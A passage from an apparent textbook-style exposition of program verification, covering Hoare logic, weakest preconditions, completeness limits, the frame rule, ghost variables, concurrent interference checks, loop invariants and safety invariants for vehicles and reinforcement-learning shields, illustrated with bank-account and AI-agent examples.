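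A stronger intermediate assertion works with more second steps. If the second withdrawal rises to 80, its precondition becomes b ≥ 80, which follows from either b = 90 or b ≥ 90, but not from b ≥ 60. If the second step instead requires a balance below 100, b = 90 still works but b ≥ 90 does not.

Someone who writes a contract often doesn't know which steps will come before or after. This is a reason to require as little and guarantee as much as possible, but an exact guarantee restricts later changes to the step itself. If withdraw guarantees b = B − 60, the bank cannot add a fee of 2 without breaking the contract. Guaranteeing only b ≥ B − 65 allows fees of up to 5. Starting from 150, this still ensures a balance of at least 85, which is enough for a second withdrawal even with the largest fee. But it is too weak for a later step that depends on the exact balance.

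### Calculating from a contract instead of a body

The rules so far need the code of each step. A modular verifier has only the contract of a procedure it calls, so it has to work backward through the contract instead. Apt and Olderog describe a rule that Hoare published for this purpose in 1971. When the contract has no ghost variables, the rule requires that, before the call, the contract's precondition holds and every new state its postcondition allows satisfies the caller's goal.

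Applying this to the first withdrawal, whose goal is b ≥ 60, gives different answers for the two contracts:

- The published contract requires that b ≥ 60 and that every number which is at least 0 is also at least 60. The second part is false, so no starting balance is enough.
- The contract with the ghost variable requires b ≥ 60 and b − 60 ≥ 60. This is b ≥ 120, the same answer as from the body.

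Applying Hoare's rule to the second contract gives a value for B, which here is the current balance. Under the published contract, the calculation returns False even for an account with a million in it.

### Programs that may not finish

A Hoare triple does not require the program to finish, and neither does wp as defined above. Dijkstra's original version holds only in states from which the step is certain to finish and make Q true. He later called the version that doesn't require the step to finish the weakest liberal precondition, or wlp. Gordon and Collavizza, however, call this liberal version the "weakest precondition".

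The difference appears in Hoare's division program, which loops forever when the divisor y is 0. For Hoare's postcondition, the liberal weakest precondition is True, because no run ends with a wrong answer. Dijkstra's weakest precondition is y > 0, because it also requires termination. For a loop that never terminates, the liberal version is True and Dijkstra's is False, whatever the postcondition.

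In Dijkstra's version, the weakest precondition for the postcondition False is always False, since no step can finish in a state that satisfies False. He called this the Law of the Excluded Miracle. In the liberal version, the weakest precondition for False holds in exactly the states from which the step never finishes.

The main fact above is not enough to prove that a sequence finishes, because the strongest postcondition describes only the runs of S₁ that finish. If S₁ always runs forever, its strongest postcondition is False, which implies anything, so the test at the join succeeds although S₂ never starts. The prover therefore has to show separately that S₁ finishes whenever P holds, and use Dijkstra's version of the weakest precondition for S₂.

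### Why loops resist calculation

Each rule for wp and sp handles one piece of a program and produces a finite formula, so the calculation ends if the program has no loops. For a thousand withdrawals in a row, reaching b ≥ 60,000 takes a thousand substitutions, which a computer can do without any information about accounts. For this reason, Frade and Pinto call writing these assertions by hand "mostly tedious."

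Computing an intermediate assertion mechanically can produce a very large formula. The backward rule for conditionals copies the goal into both branches, so twenty conditionals in a row can turn one goal into 2²⁰ copies, or just over a million, unless the prover simplifies along the way.

For a loop, the corresponding equation refers to itself:

wp(while B do S, Q) = (B ∧ wp(S, wp(while B do S, Q))) ∨ (¬B ∧ Q)

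This is true because a loop either stops at once or runs its body and then behaves like the same loop again. But using it to eliminate the loop leaves the loop on the right-hand side, so a prover can go on substituting forever.

Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a loop through a series of approximations H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on, where Hₖ describes the states from which the loop finishes correctly after at most k passes. Take a loop that withdraws 60 for as long as the balance is at least 60, with the goal b ≥ 0:

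- H₀ is 0 ≤ b < 60
- H₁ is 0 ≤ b < 120
- H₂ is 0 ≤ b < 180

The loop's weakest precondition is that Hₖ holds for some k. A person can see the pattern and write this as b ≥ 0. A program that only computes one Hₖ after another never produces that formula, and no general method finds a usable formula for every loop. Dijkstra concluded that conditionals had become reasonably straightforward, while a loop still required "the invention" of an assertion that each pass preserves.

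Once somebody supplies that assertion, the rest is mechanical again. Floyd observed in 1967 that if the programmer labels the entrances to a flowchart and at least one arrow in every loop, a machine can fill in all the other assertions. A mistaken label cannot produce a false theorem because, as Frade and Pinto point out, it only creates an implication that nobody can prove.

### When the language cannot express the assertion

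The weakest precondition and the strongest postcondition always exist as sets of states. A proof needs a formula for one of them, or for a set between them, and the assertion language may have no such formula.

Cousot gives a proof that addition is inexpressible in a language he calls abacus arithmetic, whose formulas can only compare numbers for equality and add or subtract 1. This is enough to break a sequence of two steps. Let X and Z both start at m, and let Y start at n:

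- S₁: while X ≠ 0 do (X := X − 1; Y := Y + 1)
- S₂: while Z ≠ 0 do (Z := Z − 1; Y := Y − 1)

The first loop adds m to Y, one unit at a time, and the second subtracts it, so Y ends at n. The precondition X = m ∧ Z = m ∧ Y = n and the postcondition Y = n are easy to write in abacus arithmetic. Between the loops, however, Y is m + n. When n is greater than 0, the second loop ends with Y = n only if it starts with that value, so any valid intermediate assertion would have to define addition. Abacus arithmetic cannot do this, so the triple has no proof in this language even though it is valid.

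Wand published an example of a valid but unprovable triple in 1978, and Gergely and Szöts did so independently the same year. Cousot's version uses a single loop, and the missing formula is the loop invariant.

Adding a symbol for addition solves this case, but the richer language, known as Presburger arithmetic, still cannot express multiplication. Adding multiplication as well gives the language of Peano arithmetic. The computer scientist Stephen Cook showed in 1978 that this language has a formula for every weakest precondition of a program with loops over whole numbers. The construction encodes the entire history of a loop's run as a single number. Apt and Olderog call the resulting formulas unnatural, and they would be poorly suited to contracts.

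Cook separated the weaknesses of Hoare's rules from those of the assertion language. He assumed that the language is expressive, meaning it has a formula for the strongest postcondition of every program and precondition. He also allowed the prover to use every true assertion without proving it. Under these two assumptions, Hoare's rules prove every valid triple about programs made of assignments, sequences, conditionals and loops, a property called relative completeness. If a valid triple about such a program can't be proved, the cause is therefore a limit on which assertions can be expressed or proved. Edmund Clarke later gave an equivalent definition of expressiveness that uses weakest preconditions. Bergstra and Tucker found cases where every valid triple has a proof although the language is not expressive, so Cook's condition is not necessary.

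### When no algorithm can check the implication

In general, a computer cannot satisfy Cook's second assumption, that the prover may use every true assertion. In Peano arithmetic, no algorithm decides which assertions are true, and no fixed set of axioms proves all the true ones. A prover may therefore have a correct intermediate assertion but be unable to show that it follows from the first step or is enough for the second.

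Changing the rules for programs cannot remove this limit. The triple {P} S {False} is valid exactly when S never finishes from a state that satisfies P. Cousot uses this to show that no procedure can list all the valid triples over Peano arithmetic. If one could, we could confirm that a program runs forever by waiting for {P} S {False} to appear in the list, and Turing's work on the halting problem rules out a general method for that.

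Weaker languages such as abacus arithmetic and Presburger arithmetic avoid the problem, because algorithms can decide every assertion in them. The comparisons in the account example, such as whether b = 90 implies b ≥ 60, belong to Presburger arithmetic, so a computer can settle them all. A designer of contracts thus has a reason to prefer a limited language when the steps are simple, although such a language cannot express some intermediate assertions.

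### Clarke's result for richer programming languages

For some programming languages, even Cook's assumptions are not enough. Clarke proved in 1979 that no proof system in Hoare's style can be both sound and relatively complete for a language with all of the following features, which Algol 60 and Pascal share:

1. procedures that take other procedures as parameters
2. recursion
3. static scope, where a name inside a procedure refers to the variable visible at the place of the procedure's declaration
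4. global variables in procedure bodies
5. procedures declared inside other procedures

Apt and Olderog outline the argument. Suppose that variables can take only finitely many values. A computer can then check any assertion by trying every case, so undecidable arithmetic can't explain a failure of completeness. If a sound and relatively complete system existed, a computer could generate all its proofs and so list every program S for which {True} S {False} is valid, that is, every program that never finishes. It could also list the remaining programs by running each program on all its possible inputs and noting those that finish on at least one. Every program would be on one of the two lists, so the computer could decide whether any given program ever finishes.

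For a language with the five features, no algorithm can decide this, even when variables have only two possible values. Clarke showed that such a language can simulate a machine with an unlimited queue. Each unfinished recursive call stores one entry of the queue, and procedures passed as parameters let later calls access the entries of earlier ones. The argument does not apply to programs with only loops and finitely many variables, because they have finitely many states and a computer can detect when a state repeats.

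Clarke also claimed that dropping any one of the five features, along with the ability of a procedure to take itself as a parameter, would allow a complete system. He proved this only for the case where static scope is dropped. Langmaack and Olderog found in 1980 that his argument for the case without global variables was wrong, because it relied on converting programs into a simpler form that cannot reproduce all their patterns of calls. German, Clarke and Halpern showed in 1989 that the claim itself was right, giving a sound and relatively complete system for that case in a paper of more than 90 pages.

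## Carrying facts from one step to the next

A step often requires a fact that became true several steps earlier. Suppose an account has balance b = 150. A program withdraws 60, adds 1 to a counter n of transactions, and withdraws 60 again. The last step requires b ≥ 60, and the first withdrawal leaves b = 90. But the composition rule relates only neighboring assertions, so the proof must also show that b ≥ 60 still holds after the counter step. The proof can fail here because the counter step's contract omits the balance. In other programs, it can fail because a contract describes the final state but the next step depends on an earlier state, or because another process changes the state between steps.

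### What a step leaves unchanged

A natural contract for the counter step is {n = N} n := n + 1 {n = N + 1}, where N is a ghost variable for the old count. The postcondition allows any balance b, so b ≥ 60 does not follow from the contract.

The contract's author could add b ≥ 60 to both assertions, but other programs will need other facts about other variables, including variables that don't exist yet. The rule of invariance lets the prover add such facts later:

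If {P} S {Q}, and S changes no variable that appears in R, then {P ∧ R} S {Q ∧ R}.

Here R is b ≥ 60. The counter step changes only n, so the rule gives {n = N ∧ b ≥ 60} n := n + 1 {n = N + 1 ∧ b ≥ 60}. The second withdrawal can follow because b ≥ 60 still holds. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, calls this the rule of constancy and considers it vital for scalability, because a step's contract then needs to mention only the variables that the step uses.

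A prover can scan the text of S for assignments to find the variables that S might change. The result may include variables that S never changes. If S contains "if n < 0 then b := 0", then b counts as a changed variable even when n is never negative.

A modular verifier can't look at the body, so the contract has to list the variables the body may change, in what programmers call a "modifies" clause. With the clause "modifies n", the verifier checks once that the body changes nothing except n. At each call it then discards only the facts about n and keeps b ≥ 60. Dafny has such clauses for objects, and Apt and Olderog describe a notation by Carroll Morgan that builds the list into the specification. Morgan's x : [P, Q] specifies a program that starts with P true, changes only the variables in x, and ends with Q true.

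The list also has to be precise enough. The sorting program Quicksort divides a stretch of an array into smaller and larger elements, then calls itself on each part. Sorting the right part must not disturb the left part, which is already sorted. If the contract's only limit on changes were "modifies a", where a is the whole array, we could not prove that the left part is still sorted after the second call. Foley and Hoare's 1971 specification of Quicksort avoids this by requiring the program to leave every element outside the given bounds unchanged.

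### Two names for one memory cell

The rule of invariance assumes that different variables are different parts of the state. This is false for programs that use pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. Jensen (2014) points out in *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic* that it is hard to know both what such a program changes and what it leaves unmodified.

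Let [x] stand for the contents of the cell whose address is x. The step [x] := 4 stores 4 in that cell, so {True} [x] := 4 {[x] = 4} is valid wherever the cell exists. The step doesn't change the variables x and y, which still hold the same addresses as before. The rule of invariance therefore appears to allow this:

{[y] = 3} [x] := 4 {[x] = 4 ∧ [y] = 3}

If x is 10 and y is 20, the triple holds. But if x and y are both 10, they refer to the same cell, which contains 4 after the step. Then [y] = 3 is false, even though y does not appear in the step. Computer scientists call this aliasing. The same problem occurs when two paths lead to the same file.

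Arrays can produce aliases too. Apt and Olderog give the example a[a[2]] := 1, run when a[1] and a[2] are both 2. Afterwards, a[a[2]] is 2 rather than 1, because the assignment changes a[2] from 2 to 1, and a[a[2]] then refers to a[1], which is still 2.

A prover can repair the pointer example by adding x ≠ y to the precondition. This becomes laborious with more pointers, since ten pointers need 45 such inequalities. Linked lists are worse, because the assertion has to rule out any cell shared between two lists. Reynolds shows this with a short program that reverses a list. Its invariant needs one clause to rule out sharing between the two working lists, and another if the program must leave a third list unchanged.

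### The frame rule

Separation logic, which Reynolds developed with Peter O'Hearn and others, builds the absence of sharing into the assertions. It adds two notations:

- x ↦ 3 describes a piece of memory that consists of one cell, with address x and contents 3.
- P ∗ R means that the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, where P is true of one part and R of the other.

The assertion x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3 thus implies that x and y are different addresses, and x ↦ 3 ∗ x ↦ 3 is always false because one cell can't be in both parts. O'Hearn's frame rule uses ∗ where the rule of invariance uses "and":

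If {P} S {Q}, and S changes no variable that appears in R, then {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R}.

R describes the frame, the part of the state that S is guaranteed not to change. In an example from Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification*, the step [x] := 2 has the contract {x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2}. Taking y ↦ 0 as the frame gives

{x ↦ 0 ∗ y ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 0}

A third step that needs 0 in cell y can now follow. If x and y were the same address, the precondition would be false, so the prover could not have used this triple.

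The frame rule is sound because triples in separation logic, unlike Hoare's, also require that S never access a cell missing from its memory. The contract {x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2} therefore shows that the step runs safely when the memory contains only cell x. In a larger memory the step does the same thing and leaves the additional cells unchanged, so R still holds for them.

Hongseok Yang showed that if only one valid triple is known for a step, the frame rule, the rule of consequence, and two rules for substituting and removing variables are enough to derive every other triple that follows from it.

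The frame rule doesn't help when the needed fact concerns cells that the step uses. Reynolds's example is a procedure that copies a tree by calling itself on the left branch and then on the right. The branches may share cells. Suppose the left branch contains the pairs (3, 4) and (5, 6), and the right branch is that same pair (5, 6). The contract guarantees that the left branch still represents the same values after the first call. But it allows the call to rearrange the cells so that the shared pair becomes (3, 4), which would change the right branch before the second call copies it. The procedure actually changes none of these cells. Reynolds repairs the contract by adding that every property of the existing memory that held before the call still holds after it.

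Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg use something closer to a modifies clause. In their logic, a step's contract names the sets of objects that the step may read, write or allocate, and a frame rule uses these sets to determine which facts still hold after the step.

### Relating old and new values

A modifies clause doesn't help with a variable that the step changes. Suppose a program that issues invoice numbers stores the current number x in last, then runs x := x + 1, and x must then differ from last. After the first step x = last, but the increment makes this false, so the proof needs another assertion to replace it.

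No postcondition about the final value of x alone can do this, since x may end as any whole number. As in the exact withdrawal contract, a ghost variable has to name the old value:

{x = X} x := x + 1 {x = X + 1}

The triple {x = X} x := x + 1 {x = X + 1} is true for every number X, so the prover may replace X with whatever x is known to equal. Replacing X with last gives {x = last} x := x + 1 {x = last + 1}, and x = last + 1 implies that x and last differ. Replacing X with X + 1 gives {x = X + 1} x := x + 1 {x = X + 2}. Composing the original triple with this one shows that two increments add 2.

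Apt and Olderog state two conditions for such a replacement. The step must not use the replaced variable, and it must not change any variable in the expression that replaces it. Replacing X with x breaks the second condition and gives {x = x} x := x + 1 {x = x + 1}, whose postcondition is never true.

The program must also not assign to `X`. Otherwise `x := 5; X := 4` would satisfy the contract without adding 1 to `x`. Some versions of Hoare logic therefore reserve a class of variables that only assertions may use.

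Variables for initial values also exclude programs that reach the postcondition by changing variables they should leave unchanged. A program that should put the sum of x and y in z might have the postcondition z = x + y. Apt and Olderog point out that x := 0; y := 0; z := 0 satisfies this postcondition. The program no longer meets the specification if the precondition is x = x₀ ∧ y = y₀ and the postcondition is x = x₀ ∧ y = y₀ ∧ z = x₀ + y₀.

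### Recording what has already happened

Sometimes the next step depends on an event that left no trace in the state. Suppose an AI agent may send email, but not after it has read a confidential file. It reads the file salaries.txt, adds an entry to a calendar, and then tries to send an email. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the files and the calendar are the same as they would be if the agent had skipped the first step:

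| What the agent did | Files and calendar | May it send the email? |
|---|---|---|
| added the calendar entry | entry added, salaries.txt unchanged | yes |
| read salaries.txt, then added the calendar entry | entry added, salaries.txt unchanged | no |

An assertion about the files and the calendar has the same truth value in both rows, so it cannot serve as the precondition for sending, however detailed it is. The agent's working memory differs between the rows, but an assertion about it would have to identify everything in it that came from the file.

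The remedy is a ghost variable that records the event. Let h be 0 at the start, and add the assignment h := 1 to every step that reads a confidential file. The contracts become:

- {True} read salaries.txt {h = 1}
- {h = 0} send email {h = 0}

The read's postcondition, h = 1, doesn't imply the send's precondition, h = 0, so the proof correctly fails when a send follows a read. If the calendar step comes between them, h = 1 still holds after it by the rule of invariance, because adding an entry doesn't change h.

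If the contract for the calendar step allowed h to change, the verifier could not prove h = 0 after that step and would reject even an email from an agent that had read nothing confidential. This is inconvenient but safe. Assuming h = 0 at the start of each action's proof, regardless of earlier steps, is much worse because the verifier would then accept every email.

Unlike X, which keeps one value throughout, h changes as the program runs. Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, give the condition for adding such variables safely. They may appear in the program only in assignments to variables of the same kind. They then can't influence any test or any of the program's original variables, so deleting them after the proof doesn't change how the program behaves. The triple about the whole program stays valid as long as its precondition and postcondition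 don't mention them.

A gatekeeper that decides while the agent is running must actually store h. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes such a monitor for the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor keeps a variable that starts at 0 and becomes 1 at the first read, and it stops the program if the program tries to send a message when the value is 1. Schneider also requires that the program be unable to change this variable and that the monitor recognize every way of reading a file or sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. A contract for email alone is therefore not enough if an agent can also send data by requesting a web page.

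The rule about h is also stricter than its purpose requires. It blocks an email about lunch if the agent has read salaries.txt, even if the email reveals nothing about salaries. Schneider explains that a monitor can't enforce "no information leaks" directly, because whether a message carries information about the file depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. It therefore has to enforce a stricter rule that it can check.

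A limit on total spending needs a ghost variable for the same reason. Suppose an agent may spend at most 100 in all. The account balance doesn't show how much it has spent, because deposits also change it. If the balance starts at 500 and the agent pays 40 and then 30, a deposit of 70 brings it back to 500. Let s be the total spent so far, and let paying an amount a have this contract:

{s = T ∧ T + a ≤ 100} pay a {s = T + a}

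Here T is a ghost variable for the old total. After payments of 40 and 30, s is 70. Another payment of 40 fails the precondition because 70 + 40 is 110, while a payment of 20 satisfies it. The deposit doesn't change s, so it doesn't affect either result.

The exact total matters because if the assertion after the payments were only s ≤ 100, s could be 95, and the prover could not verify the payment of 20. A separate limit on each payment, such as 50, would allow payments of 40, 30 and 40, which total 110.

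Schneider notes that some rules about the past need ever more memory, for instance when a monitor has to store a sum that grows without bound. The spending limit doesn't have this problem. If amounts are whole numbers, s can take at most 101 values, from 0 to 100.

### When another process changes the state

Two correct proofs can still fail to combine if the programs run at the same time. Apt and Olderog give an example with x starting at 0. One program adds 1 to x twice, and the other sets x to 2, so each ends with x = 2 when run alone. When they run together, x ends as 2 if the assignment x := 2 comes last, 4 if it comes first, and 3 if it comes between the two additions.

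Checking every possible order soon becomes impractical, and testing may never produce the order that goes wrong. Owicki and Gries check the proof instead. Each program first gets an ordinary proof, as if it were running alone, with an assertion before every step and one at the end. The prover then considers every action T in the other program and every assertion R in this proof, and shows that T can't make R false:

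{R ∧ pre(T)} T {R}

Here pre(T) is the precondition of T in the other program's proof. The prover may assume pre(T) because T only runs when it holds. If all these triples are valid in both directions, the proofs are free of interference, and the two programs running together establish both postconditions. The checks are fairly mechanical but numerous. Ten assertions in one program and twenty assignments in the other give 200 triples to check in one direction.

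For the two withdrawals of 60, the assertion between them is b ≥ 60. Suppose that another process withdraws 50, with the precondition b ≥ 50. The test is

{b ≥ 60 ∧ b ≥ 50} b := b − 50 {b ≥ 60}

By the assignment axiom, b − 50 ≥ 60 must hold beforehand, which means b ≥ 110. The precondition guarantees only b ≥ 60, so the test fails. In the account that starts at 150, the first withdrawal leaves 90, the other process reduces this to 40, and the second withdrawal overdraws the account. Other outside actions give different results:

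| Outside action | Its precondition | Assertion to preserve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| withdraw 50 | b ≥ 50 | b ≥ 60 | fails, since 90 becomes 40 |
| withdraw 50 | b ≥ 110 | b ≥ 60 | passes |
| deposit 50 | True | b ≥ 60 | passes |
| deposit 50 | True | b = 90 | fails, since 90 becomes 140 |

The second withdrawal still works after the deposit, but the deposit invalidates a proof that uses b = 90 as the intermediate assertion. Owicki and Gries therefore recommend weakening assertions until other processes no longer interfere with them. Weakening b = 90 to b ≥ 60 fixes the last row, because b ≥ 60 is enough for the second withdrawal, but the first row can't be fixed this way because b ≥ 60 is already the weakest assertion that works there.

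If the other process withdraws only when the balance is at least 110, as in the second row, it has to check and withdraw as one indivisible action. Otherwise the balance could fall between the two. Owicki and Gries write this as "await b ≥ 110 then b := b − 50". The process waits until the condition is true and then acts without interruption.

Requiring a larger balance at the start seems like another simple repair, but no fixed lower bound passes the test. For b ≥ 110 to survive a withdrawal of 50, the balance must be at least 160, and so on. The proof needs to know that the other process withdraws only once. A ghost variable, done, can record this. It starts as false, and the other process sets it to true in the same indivisible action as its withdrawal. The assertions then depend on done:

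| Point in the program | If done is false | If done is true |
|---|---|---|
| before the first withdrawal of 60 | b ≥ 170 | b ≥ 120 |
| between the withdrawals | b ≥ 110 | b ≥ 60 |
| after the second withdrawal | b ≥ 50 | b ≥ 0 |

The withdrawal of 50 moves the program from the middle column to the right-hand column, and every row allows for it. A starting balance of 170 is therefore enough for all three withdrawals, in any order. *Control Predicates Are Better than Dummy Variables for Representing Program Control* instead favors assertions that refer directly to the point the other process has reached, so a variable like `done` is unnecessary.

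These calculations treat each withdrawal as indivisible. On a real machine, b := b − 60 may first read b and later write the result. Both processes could then read 150 before one writes 90 and the other overwrites it with 100. The account ends with 100, although the withdrawals total 110. Owicki and Gries exclude such cases by requiring either an indivisible action or an assignment that refers only once to a variable shared with another process.

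The test also assumes that all processes see changes to memory in the same order, which modern processors and compilers don't always ensure. In *Owicki-Gries Reasoning for Weak Memory Models*, Lahav and Vafeiadis show that the original method is unsound without this assumption. They restore soundness for part of C's memory model by making the interference check stricter.

The prover also needs the code and proof of every other process, which nobody may have for an account that other people and programs use. Cliff Jones's rely-guarantee method, which Apt and Olderog describe, adds two conditions to each contract. The rely condition states which outside changes the step can tolerate, and the guarantee condition limits the changes the step makes. The withdrawals could rely on b′ ≥ b, where b is the balance before an outside change and b′ is the balance after it. Any change that satisfies this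 condition preserves b ≥ 60. A process that guarantees that it only makes deposits can then run alongside the withdrawals without anyone inspecting its code, but a process that withdraws 50 can't give that guarantee.

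## Sequences of unknown length

A sequence of n steps needs n − 1 intermediate assertions, so a prover who doesn't know n can't write them one by one. The number of times a loop runs may depend on its input, and an AI agent may keep acting until somebody switches it off. Calculating the assertions by substitution doesn't help either, because on a loop the substitutions can go on forever. The prover needs a single assertion that holds between each step and the next.

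An invariant of S is an assertion I for which {I} S {I} is valid. The postcondition of one run of S is then the precondition of the next, so connecting them requires no further proof. The composition rule gives {I} S; S {I}, and applying it repeatedly extends the result to any number of runs.

If several different actions each preserve I, any sequence of them also preserves I, whatever its order or length. For the account, a deposit preserves b ≥ 0, and so does the withdrawal that first checks whether b ≥ 60. Customers can therefore mix the two indefinitely without an overdraft. The unchecked withdrawal can't be included, because it needs b ≥ 60 and the invariant guarantees only b ≥ 0. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) describes the same pattern in object-oriented programs, where an object's "class invariant" must hold when the program creates the object and after every operation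 on it.

### The loop rule

Hoare's rule for loops adds a stopping condition:

If {I ∧ B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I ∧ ¬B}.

The justification is by induction on the number of passes. I holds after zero passes because it is the precondition. Suppose it holds after k passes and the loop continues. Then B is also true, so the triple about S applies and I holds after k + 1 passes. So if the loop stops, I holds, and B is false because the loop stops only when B is false. Hoare noted that the argument covers "even no iterations".

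To use the rule in a larger proof, the prover has to show three things:

1. The starting state satisfies I.
2. Each pass preserves I.
3. I, together with ¬B, implies the result the prover wants.

In Hoare's division program, I is x = r + y·q and B is y ≤ r. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves r + y·q unchanged. The subtraction relies on B, since r − y is a nonnegative whole number only if y ≤ r.

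Furia and colleagues see an invariant as a generalized form of the postcondition, which suggests a way to look for invariants. Euclid's algorithm, for example, finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers by subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. From 18 and 12 it goes to 6 and 12, and then to 6 and 6. The postcondition is that the final number is the greatest common divisor of the original pair. The invariant is that the current pair has the same greatest common divisor as the original pair, which is true throughout. When the two numbers are equal, their greatest common divisor is that number, so the invariant becomes the postcondition.

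The loop rule doesn't show that a loop stops. To prove that it does, a prover usually finds a variant, a quantity that is always a nonnegative whole number and decreases on every pass. In Euclid's algorithm, the larger of the two numbers is a variant. This argument needs a second invariant, that both numbers are positive. If one of them were 0, the program could subtract 0 from the other forever.

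Gordon gives a loop for which we can prove what holds if it stops without proving that it always stops. While X is greater than 1, the loop replaces X with 3X + 1 if X is odd and with half of X if X is even. When he wrote his notes in 2009, nobody knew whether this stops for every starting value. But X ≥ 1 is easily shown to be an invariant, and the loop stops only when X > 1 is false. So if X starts at 1 or more and the loop stops, X is 1.

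### True statements that fail as invariants

An assertion can be true at every join and still be useless in the loop rule. Let x and y be whole numbers that start at 0, and let the repeated step be x := x + y; y := y + 1.

| Passes completed | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |

The value of x never becomes negative, but the step does not preserve x ≥ 0, because from x = 0 and y = −1 it produces x = −1. The program never reaches that starting state, but the triple {x ≥ 0} S {x ≥ 0} still covers it because x ≥ 0 allows any value of y. As with the two withdrawals from 150, the sequence is correct, but the assertions used in the proof are too weak to show it.

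The weakest precondition for x ≥ 0 to hold after the step is x + y ≥ 0, which x ≥ 0 alone does not imply. Adding y ≥ 0 to the assertion is enough, because x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 together imply both x + y ≥ 0 and y + 1 ≥ 0. The starting state satisfies both parts, so x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0 is an invariant, and it implies x ≥ 0.

A stronger assertion is thus easier to prove here than a weaker one. The prover must show more after the step but may also assume more before it.

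*Understanding IC3* calls a state like x = 0, y = −1 a counterexample to inductiveness. IC3, Bradley's algorithm for checking hardware designs and other systems, uses such states to search for the missing assertions. Bradley takes two strategies from Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli. The prover can invent one strong assertion, or prove a helper assertion first and then use it. The second strategy works in the example because y ≥ 0 is an invariant by itself.

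Invariants can't always be proved one at a time. In one of Bradley's examples, x and y start at 1, and each pass simultaneously replaces both with x + y. Neither y ≥ 1 nor x ≥ 0 is an invariant alone: a pass from x = −1, y = 1 breaks y ≥ 1, and a pass from x = 0, y = −1 breaks x ≥ 0. Together they are an invariant, because if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, then x + y ≥ 1.

Another approach is to assume that the assertion has held for several passes in a row and show that it holds after the next one. Bradley notes that for a system with finitely many states, some number of passes is always enough, although it may be far too large in practice. With unlimited whole numbers, there may be no such number. In the program above, starting from x = 5 and y = −3 gives x the values 5, 2, 0 and −1, so three nonnegative values in a row don't guarantee a fourth. Starting with a lower y and a suitable x gives a longer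 run of nonnegative values before the first negative one.

### A car that has not crashed yet

In the program with x and y, the next step is fixed and the dangerous states never occur. But a system that chooses its own actions may enter a state that is still acceptable but leads to disaster.

Suppose a car drives straight toward a fixed obstacle at speed v, and d is the distance left. Its brakes can slow it by up to 5 m/s every second. The goal is to keep d ≥ 0, so that the car never passes the obstacle's position. At 20 m/s, the car needs 4 seconds to stop and averages 10 m/s while braking, so it travels 40 m. If it is 30 m from the obstacle, d ≥ 0 still holds, but the car will crash whatever the driver does. Even with full braking, it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

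In robotics, this is called an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it as a state from which every path the aircraft can fly eventually passes through a forbidden state.

A usable invariant has to exclude these states. From speed v, stopping takes v/5 seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/10. The car can stop in time if this is at most d:

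v² ≤ 10d

The assertion v² ≤ 10d implies d ≥ 0, because v² is never negative. Full braking also preserves it. After t seconds of braking, the speed is v − 5t and the distance is d − vt + 2.5t², so the left side becomes v² − 10vt + 25t² and the right side becomes 10d − 10vt + 25t². Both sides have changed by the same amount, so the inequality still holds. Once the car stops, neither side changes.

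Other actions preserve the invariant only if there is enough room. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a train that must stop before a given point. The controller may accelerate only if the train could still brake in time after accelerating until the next decision. The table applies this test to the car at 20 m/s, with a decision every second and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s².

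| Action for the next second | Distance covered | Speed afterward | Braking distance from there | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full braking | 17.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 40 m |
| constant speed | 20 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m |
| acceleration | 21 m | 22 m/s | 48.4 m | 69.4 m |

At 65 m from the obstacle, the car may brake or keep its speed, but not accelerate. Each permitted action preserves v² ≤ 10d, so the driver can keep choosing among permitted actions however long the journey lasts.

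A proof that uses only d ≥ 0 can succeed for a bad reason. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a faulty controller that checks only whether the car could pass the obstacle before the next decision. The model also assumes that the obstacle is at least one braking distance away at each decision. This assumption seems reasonable because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car.

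In the example, the car starts at rest 1 m from the obstacle and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second. It is then 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 m to stop. But the assumption rules out an obstacle only 0.1 m away, so in the model the obstacle has to move. The prover accepts "the car has not passed the obstacle" as an invariant and reports that the controller is safe, although the car would hit a stationary obstacle.

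Selvaraj and colleagues also require the invariant to be strong enough to let the obstacle stay put. For this model they use v² ≤ 2bd, the general form of v² ≤ 10d, where b is the car's braking rate. The proof then correctly fails for the faulty controller. It succeeds for a corrected controller, which also leaves room to brake after the next decision.

### Recoverable states in shielding and predictive control

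The states that satisfy v² ≤ 10d are recoverable, meaning that some choice of actions keeps the car safe from then on. Elementary physics gives the formula for a car. A computer can sometimes calculate the set of recoverable states directly for other systems.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, do this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They add a shield that checks each action the learner chooses and replaces unsafe ones. In their motivating example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before anything abnormal is detectable.

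To build the shield, they treat safety as a game between the system and its environment, which the system wins if it never enters a bad state. The "winning region" is the set of recoverable states, from which the system can win whatever the environment does. If there are finitely many states, a computer can find this region by starting with all the states that aren't bad and repeatedly removing those where no action is certain to keep the system within the remaining set, until no more need removing.

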